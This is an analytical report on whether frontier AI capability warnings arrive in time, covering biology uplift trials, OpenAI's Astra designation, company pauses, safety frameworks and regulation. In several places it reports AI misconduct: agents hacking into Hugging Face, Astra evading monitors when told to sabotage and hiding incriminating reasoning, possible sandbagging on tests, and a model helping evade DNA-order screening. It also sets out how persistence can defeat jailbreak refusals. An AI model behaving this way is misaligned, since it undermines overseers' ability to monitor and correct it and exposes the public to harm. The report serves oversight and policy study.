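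If the same gap applied, an open model released in September 2026 would perform like a closed model from between February and May. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February, and Mythos Preview appeared in the middle of that period. The estimate is rough. AISI cautions that it can't predict from its comparison whether open models will match the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and a joint UK and US assessment in July found that another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models. But some attackers plausibly had roughly the ability that OpenAI had called High in February, without any of the safeguards that the rating requires.

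On this reading, the February designation gave everyone else several months' warning of what open models would soon be able to do. But only OpenAI had promised to act on that warning, and its promise covered only its own models.

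## The record in biology

No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known, so the record in biology consists of experiments and the decisions companies based on them. No incident comparable to the Hugging Face break-in has shown whether those decisions were right.

### OpenAI's trial of January 2024

OpenAI's trial, meant as a step towards an early-warning system, compared people who had GPT-4 with people who had only the internet. Each group had 25 experts with PhDs in biology and laboratory experience, and 25 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students with GPT-4 used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals.

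Participants had five hours for five written tasks. Specialists scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it contained the key steps) and for completeness (whether it contained the details needed to carry them out). Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. People with GPT-4 were no faster, and their answers were no more original.

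None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made, although the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that. With only 25 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger, and the correction raises that threshold.

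There was no agreed level of accuracy that would count as dangerous, so OpenAI provisionally used a score of 8 out of 10. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, though again the differences weren't statistically significant.

OpenAI also questioned whether statistical significance was the right standard. Significance tests mainly guard against false positives, but in a warning system a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm. Evaluators should arguably ask whether the data rule out a worrying effect, though a trial of this size usually can't rule one out.

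The researchers found more dangerous information online than they had expected. Bioterrorism is nevertheless rare, so they suspected that the main obstacles were laboratory access and expertise, which written answers measure poorly or not at all.

### Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test

According to Anthropic, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) compares models with an expert baseline set by scientists who answered questions in their own speciality.

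| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% |
| Experts | 21.6% |
| Novices with the internet and AI models | 27.7% |
| Best model by June 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 57.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | about 61% |

The novices' scores come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer-based biology tasks. Mythos Preview's score is in *Section 2*, an online extract from Anthropic's system card for that model. The expert baseline and GPT-6.2 Astra's score are in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The comparison is rough because testers treat refused questions differently and may not all have used the same selection of questions.

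Across all its tests, the novice study reports that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times, which is still a very large improvement.

Models overtook experts on such questions early. OpenAI uses 350 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, on which humans score 40% on average. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), every model it compared beat that average, including GPT-4o, released in May 2024. OpenAI did not treat any model as High in biology until 14 months after that release. So either a better-than-expert score on these questions doesn't mark the point at which a model becomes dangerous, or OpenAI was more than a year late.

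### Anthropic's planning trials

Before its March 2025 notice, Anthropic ran small studies in which its own employees and participants from an outside company, Sepal AI, wrote whole plans for acquiring a biological weapon instead of answering separate questions. Groups with either of the two newest Claude models, one of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seemed to do better than those with only the internet. But even the best plan written with a model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded that its models could not reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps.

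The trials of the Claude 4 models gave a clearer result. Participants had up to two days to write plans, which biodefence experts graded against a detailed rubric. Those with Claude used a version without safeguards. Plans written with Claude, especially with Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group's and had substantially fewer critical failures.

A virology trial with Mythos Preview continued the trend in 2026. Average scores ranged from 0.27 out of 1 in the control group to 0.68 with Mythos Preview working as an agent (*Section 2*). Participants helped by Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for those helped by the older Claude Opus 4.6.

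A plan's score can therefore more than double while the plan still contains several mistakes, each likely to ruin it. This is the all-or-nothing problem that makes dangerous abilities hard to forecast. Going from 6.6 failures to 4.3 is progress, but it doesn't show how far away a working plan is. A few people may also have produced plans with no critical failures, which the average wouldn't show, and those few matter more than the average if one person could cause the harm.

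### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of Active Site's trial, which tested whether novices could do laboratory work rather than describe it. From June to August 2025, 153 people worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques.

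Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models without safety filters from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had already received four hours of training in using AI models. Participants got goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

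The five tasks used harmless materials and together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which Active Site had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
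| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people with high attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. But there were other signs that AI helped. People with AI completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Active Site tracked.

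Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their chances.

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Active Site had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

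The models were particularly unreliable in the DNA task, where participants had to assemble two plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

That same summer, SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent, a new OpenAI model, on a narrower task of the same kind, which was to write code that designs DNA fragments for a common assembly method. The model got a perfect score in nearly every run. Much of the difference may be because SecureBio's specialists had defined the problem precisely, while the novices had to define it themselves.

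The models were out of date by the time the results appeared. The trial began with Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others. GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, and by April the best VCT score was more than 13 percentage points higher than in June 2025. The results are good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about later ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case, partly because people may get better at using AI and may connect it to laboratory tools.

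### Why plans and laboratory work give different results

Novices with AI did much better on written tasks but only slightly better, if at all, in the laboratory. One likely reason is that a participant can copy a model's answer into a written plan without understanding it, in which case the score partly measures the model's knowledge. In the laboratory, the participant has to apply that knowledge, and a mistake at one step can spoil all the later ones.

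Novices may also not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI found that it still gave incorrect details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. A test with questions written by experts doesn't show whether novices would know what to ask, because the experts have already worked that out.

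Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single AI model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have, either. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong in an experiment. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more likely to grow cells successfully. More practice might still have helped, though this trial provides no evidence that it would.

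The length of the trials probably matters too. Anthropic's planners had at most two days, while Active Site's participants had eight weeks. If a model mainly saves time, people who use it will have a large advantage over two days, but those without it may catch up over eight weeks. In the cell-growing task, people with AI saved six days, which fits this explanation. The advantage over months is probably more relevant to safety, since a determined attacker may have plenty of time.

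The results may also be closer than they look. From a starting accuracy of 5%, the interval in the computer-based study begins at an improvement of about 2.4 times, and Active Site's interval ends at 2.62 times. An improvement of 2.5 times would fall just inside both intervals, although there is no particular reason to expect the same effect on such different tasks.

Laboratory results are closer to the danger the thresholds describe, so they deserve more weight when the models are comparable, but they arrive late. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test that lies somewhere between the two approaches. It has 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI reasons that older tests, which use charts and images selected for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. Testers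 can run the new test on every new model, but it doesn't show whether a novice could act on the model's interpretation.

### From notice to designation in 2025

Anthropic gave notice on 19 March 2025 that its models were getting closer to the threshold for AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. It activated those protections 64 days later, on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called this a precaution, because improved test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons.

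OpenAI's interval was shorter. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had warned it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High in biology. About four weeks later, on 17 July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High.

It did so without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and the model's test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology troubleshooting questions. It beat them on ProtocolQA but scored below the median expert. The clearest improvement was in finding and combining information from scientific papers. SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten questions that depended on this, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

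The scores may also have been too low. Partway through SecureBio's tests, ChatGPT agent began to answer after one short step of reasoning instead of a long series of searches, and did worse than o3 on some questions. SecureBio attributed this to an apparent change in how the product worked.

OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together take a model across the threshold even if none looked important by itself. This is a sensible way to avoid missing a gradual change, but it means the date of the designation shows when OpenAI stopped being comfortable with its uncertainty, not when the capability arrived.

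In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the alert threshold for the company's first critical level covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company did not find that the model had reached the critical level itself, so there is no second date from which to measure how much warning the alert gave.

Nine weeks and four weeks are both much shorter than the six months assumed for building safeguards in the earlier lead-time example. Anthropic could manage with nine weeks because it had started work on its filters before the notice. Governments and DNA suppliers had less information, though they did have Anthropic's guess from 2023 that the risks might become real in two to three years. The company activated the stronger protections about 22 months after making that guess, so it was a good forecast of the company's own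 decision, though the predicted date was slightly too late.

### The evidence at the end of 2026

By mid-2026, the threshold for helping novices no longer distinguished between leading models. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 family, it treated all three models as High in biology, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, by SecureBio, describes Sol, the largest, as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology tests. Attention moved to the higher thresholds, which concern new weapons and more skilled attackers.

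Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for new ones CB-2. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It acknowledged that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also acknowledged that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers with ample resources. In a post about the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't get anywhere else.

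Anthropic again found, "with some uncertainty", that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, because it could not functionally replace rare experts. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for the decision, pointed out that the decision depended heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026. Studies with people are probably better evidence of whether a model can replace an expert, but Anthropic had found such studies too slow to keep up with new models.

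An earlier automated result shows why the decision is difficult. On a task that involved predicting the function of genetic sequences, Mythos Preview scored on average above the 75th percentile of leading US specialists in machine learning for biology, but not consistently above the 90th. CB-2 concerns a few hundred exceptional people. A model can outperform most specialists and still be unable to replace those few, but the margin is getting small.

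OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate biology tests for the High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the High tests and slightly better on the Critical ones. He doubts that it deserves a Critical rating, though he isn't confident, and he worries that it may have deliberately done badly. OpenAI had found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than it had with GPT-6 Astra.

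SecureBio's independent tests also gave mixed results. The new model scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on VCT and modestly higher on a test about human pathogens, but lower on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. A version without safeguards rebuilt published biological AI tools from scientific papers and in some cases matched or beat the original performance. SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological capability.

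SecureBio's most consequential finding came from testing an early version with OpenAI's outer filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier models had refused every time, but this one refused only 2.1% of requests. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused every request. SecureBio reported the weakness on 30 October, before the model's release, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request.

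OpenAI also tried some new approaches, which Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes:

- One test asked the model to predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments.
- Another asked it to invent new methods in computational biology, and graded their accuracy and novelty separately.
- In a simulated laboratory, it had to carry out work on harmless organisms that would take several weeks in reality, recovering from its own mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI says it does not yet have even an indicative threshold for "concerning uplift" on this test, much the same gap it had identified in January 2024.
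- Two leading experts in pandemic science asked a version without safeguards for ideas about new threats. They found that it struggled to combine known concepts in creative ways.

The experts' finding is reassuring but narrow, because they used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge who was just starting to look for ideas. The first part of OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns an expert, who could ask much better questions and might already have an idea.

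### Verdicts without an attack

| Signal | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's notice of March 2025 and stronger protections in May | Cannot be checked, but probably not late |
| OpenAI's notice of June 2025 and High designation in July | Cannot be checked, but probably not late |
| Google DeepMind's alert of August 2025 | Cannot be checked |
| Anthropic's 2026 findings that its models are below CB-2 | No alarm, and a missed one is possible |
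| OpenAI's November 2026 rating of High, not Critical | No alarm, and a missed one looks less likely |

Active Site's trial is the closest thing to a check on the 2025 alarms, because some participants could use Claude Opus 4 and o3 without safety filters. Only nine people completed the central tasks, and five of them had no AI. All participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and no need to hide their work. If these models had already made novices dangerous, people with AI would probably have done clearly better. The alarms therefore probably didn't come late, at least for the threshold about novices. The same results suggest that OpenAI was right not to raise an alarm over GPT-4 in January 2024, since it was a much weaker model.

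That leaves timely alarms and false ones, and we can't distinguish between them from the trial. We would need to know whether a somewhat better model crossed the threshold soon afterwards, which would require another large laboratory trial with newer models and a threshold for how much help counts as significant. In the earlier worked example, which used invented figures, that threshold was a doubling of the chance of success. Active Site's best estimate, a 1.4-fold increase, is below a doubling, but its interval extends above it.

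In May 2025, Anthropic said it could no longer rule out the danger from Opus 4. That statement was accurate even if the model was harmless. Even Active Site's trial couldn't rule out a doubling of novices' chances of success.

The absence of attacks since then provides very little evidence. Suppose, using invented rates, that a major biological attack happens on average once every 20 years without AI and once every 10 years with it. The chance of no attack in the 18 months from June 2025 to December 2026 is about 93% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. Someone who started out thinking both rates equally likely should put about 52% on the lower one after those 18 months. It would take about 46 years without an attack for the evidence to favour the lower rate by ten to one. Even then, the safeguards might explain the lower rate.

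Whether a model crosses CB-2 also depends on how the threshold is worded. Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the version Anthropic used before May 2026, but it did not cross the new one. A laboratory trial could hardly settle which wording better matches the danger, because it would require highly skilled teams to try to make something new and dangerous.

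## Whether warnings are acted on in time

The fifth premise is that someone acts on a warning while doing so can still help. The clearest test so far is OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026, although the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier makes the evidence harder to interpret.

### From a test result to a decision

Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, a test result passes through several hands before the company has to change anything:

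1. Staff run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI picked in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from across the company. It decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or asks for more evidence, such as expert testing.
3. If the model has crossed it, a second report describes the safeguards, how well they work and what risk remains. The group then recommends whether to go ahead.
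4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
5. A safety committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

No one has to act on a high score alone. The advisory group weighs all the evidence, including doubts about the test, and can find that a model above an indicative threshold is still below the real one. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and the chief executive can reject the group's advice or act without it. Only the board can overrule the chief executive. Employees provide a modest check, as they can ask for a summary of the results and the recommendation, and can report suspected violations.

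For a model at the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. But the framework gives examples of safeguards only for High. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August, 11 days after the Astra warning, Axios reported that the company was still rewriting it. OpenAI therefore had to work out what a Critical model required when it already had a model that might be one. The main benefit of an earlier alert would have been more time for this work.

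### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements. A strict reader of the framework might have expected a broader pause, but on 7 August the company had found only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it immediately began setting stricter requirements. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it had controls that it considered good enough.

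The warning came less than three weeks after OpenAI connected its own models to the Hugging Face break-in, and some of the measures taken in response to the two overlap. The table separates them as far as possible using the company's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September.

| Prompted by | What stopped | What OpenAI added |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face break-in | Runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, until OpenAI had checked each kind of work; some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks | Stronger isolation of research systems; monitoring of training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
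| The Astra warning | Work with Astra that did not meet the strictest security requirements, much of which was still on hold on 18 August | The strictest security for all work with Astra; more protection for its weights; monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, including outside training and tests |
| Apparently both | The largest planned training run, until 28 August | A demand for stronger evidence that models behave as intended throughout training |

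The two-week pause, which got most of the publicity, was thus a response to the break-in. The evaluation's clearest effects were tighter controls on Astra and a slower release. We can't tell how OpenAI would have responded to the same test results at a calmer time, because its staff were already rebuilding the company's security when the results came in, and nobody needed persuading that a model could attack real systems.

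OpenAI restarted the large run three weeks after the warning and four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the company resumed work on a more capable successor before it had publicly settled how dangerous the current model was. That is defensible if the new controls were adequate. At the start of September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

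The break-in also led to a better rule for alerts. In June, on-call staff saw no need to stop a run that the monitoring software had flagged. Under the new rule, the system should send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert suggests that a model has breached a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. In July, the agents took up to 13 hours to get from initial access to administrator control at Hugging Face, so a response within an hour could have stopped them if the software had detected the break-in.

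These measures went well beyond what OpenAI would have needed to do just to look careful. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work.

### Limits at release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. It first gave access to selected organisations in a programme called Daybreak and planned to add paying users and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

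Most customers got a restricted version of OpenAI's Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version reviews code and repairs flaws, but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that an attacker could use a flaw. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders later. The restrictions also prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The safeguards therefore hinder defenders too, at a time when attackers are using AI more.

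OpenAI also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. In the company's tests, the model refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one request past the model. The attacker would still have to get past separate software that looks for abuse, and OpenAI could detect the pattern of attempts later.

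OpenAI relies on training and monitoring to limit the harm that Astra, the first model it considered Critical, might cause on its own. The monitors read Astra's reasoning as well as its actions, but they have become less reliable. OpenAI admits in its safety overview that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating in its reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade the monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage, though it broke fewer restrictions than its predecessor in ordinary tests.

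### Whether a warning binds a company

The Astra case is good evidence that a warning can change what a company does. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests it may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI acted before it had proof, published its finding the next day, and delayed its most important product while preparing to sell shares to the public.

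The risk of losing staff can also push a company to act on a warning. Several senior OpenAI safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She thinks what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not how long the delay is.

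But OpenAI decided for itself when it had met the standard. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and staff are supposed to set a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. The framework does not state those pass marks, and without one set in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether the 91.5% refusal rate is a pass. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, but objected that it gives no level of assurance and therefore "isn't much of a commitment". A company can also reword a threshold as its models get close to it, as Anthropic did in biology.

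These weaknesses are common across the industry. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the twelve companies it assessed a median score of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The SaferAI researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
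|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The widest gap is in governance, which covers who decides, who checks them and what the public learns. Companies could copy much of this from older industries without any new science, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive in charge of risk. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause in development. SaferAI's researchers conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

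A score of 18% means that an outsider who has read a company's framework will often be unable to predict how the company will respond to a warning, or to show afterwards that it broke a promise. It doesn't mean that companies take 18% of the precautions they should, because the scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The scores also predate the 2026 revisions, and the criteria are based on an ideal from an earlier paper by one of the same researchers.

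Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents reported in late July, including the one at the UK institute, led to the pause. Anthropic has no capability threshold for cybersecurity, so no test result could have obliged it to stop. Real incidents led both companies to pause training, but a threshold led to further action only at OpenAI.

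### Competitors who may not stop

A company that pauses alone may lose customers and investors while its rivals build the same dangerous ability. Each company might therefore be willing to stop only if the others did too. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list on the stock market. Axios observed that both were taking precautions but "neither is stopping". Freedman expected market pressure to affect how long any pause lasted.

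The companies also can't easily see what their rivals are doing. On 14 August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. About two weeks later it disclosed its pause of several weeks, which may well have been under way when it made that statement. In mid-August, OpenAI would have seemed to be the only one of the two slowing down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

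More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies endorsed it within hours. The letter does not commit any of the companies to stop, but it is fairly strong evidence that they see competition as an obstacle to acting on warnings.

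OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The last condition would restrain OpenAI if its rival had fairly good safeguards. It would do very little if the rival had published a model's weights, since users can remove the safeguards from such a model. Almost any safeguards OpenAI used would then count as stronger, and its own judgement about the overall risk would be the only real limit. SaferAI's researchers warn more generally that standards may fall across the industry when companies measure risk against what competitors have already released.

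### How much time one company's warning gives everyone else

OpenAI can delay Astra, but hospitals, software makers and power companies also have to prepare for models that OpenAI doesn't control. When the company described its new safeguards in August, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

AISI's estimate, the best available, put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tests. If the same gap applies to Astra, an open model with similar cyber skills will appear between early January and early April 2027. That gives the rest of the world about five to eight months from OpenAI's warning on 7 August to prepare. Even if it started on the day of the warning, an organisation that needs six months to improve its defences would finish somewhere between one month too late and two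 months early.

The real gap could be longer, because open models may not keep up with an advance as large as Astra's. It could also be shorter for attackers who steal a model or buy access through an illegal reseller. Another company could also release a closed model of similar ability sooner, with weaker limits on who may use it.

OpenAI gave everyone else almost four weeks' extra notice by announcing Astra's abilities before the release. The controls it built in those weeks protect only its own models, so for other organisations the announcement was the more lasting benefit of the alarm. But the framework doesn't require the company to tell the public as soon as it suspects that a model is Critical. It promises to publish results for major releases, which would have been too late to give this extra notice.

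### What laws and public commitments require

Two laws now refer to the companies' frameworks. One, the EU's AI Act, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. SaferAI's researchers explain that a provider can show compliance by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria.

As published in July 2025, the code covers all three things an early warning needs. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, which can be capability thresholds, although this still leaves the choice of tiers to the companies. They estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier that their existing models have reached. They also have independent outside evaluators test their models, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they can't find a qualified evaluator.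 The forecasts are particularly useful because a regulator can compare them with what happens and learn how much lead time a company's plans really allow.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they set and assess capability thresholds, how they use third parties to assess risks, and how they manage risks from models that they use only internally. It lets each company choose the level of its thresholds and does not require forecasts like the European ones.

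A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although SaferAI's researchers consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings, so the maximum fine per violation is about a millionth of each company's expected value. The law may also encourage developers to write vague frameworks, because precise commitments are easier to break. The risk to a company's reputation is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines, since a company that ignored a warning would have to explain why it had departed from its published policy.

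The newest commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises its subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord originally had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

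| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

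An outside auditor could fill one of the biggest gaps that SaferAI found. However, Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and hiring one by December 31 does little to establish what the auditor will be allowed to see. None of the five milestones mentions capability thresholds or forecasts. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The controls are therefore aimed more at incidents like the one at Hugging Face than at late warnings about what a model can do.

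The US government also reviews advanced models before release if companies agree. President Trump ordered a framework for these reviews in June 2026, and officials finished it by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework. Government testers may well catch something a company missed or played down. But if the criteria stay secret, outsiders won't know which results would lead the government to object, or whether the government could do anything if the company released the model anyway.
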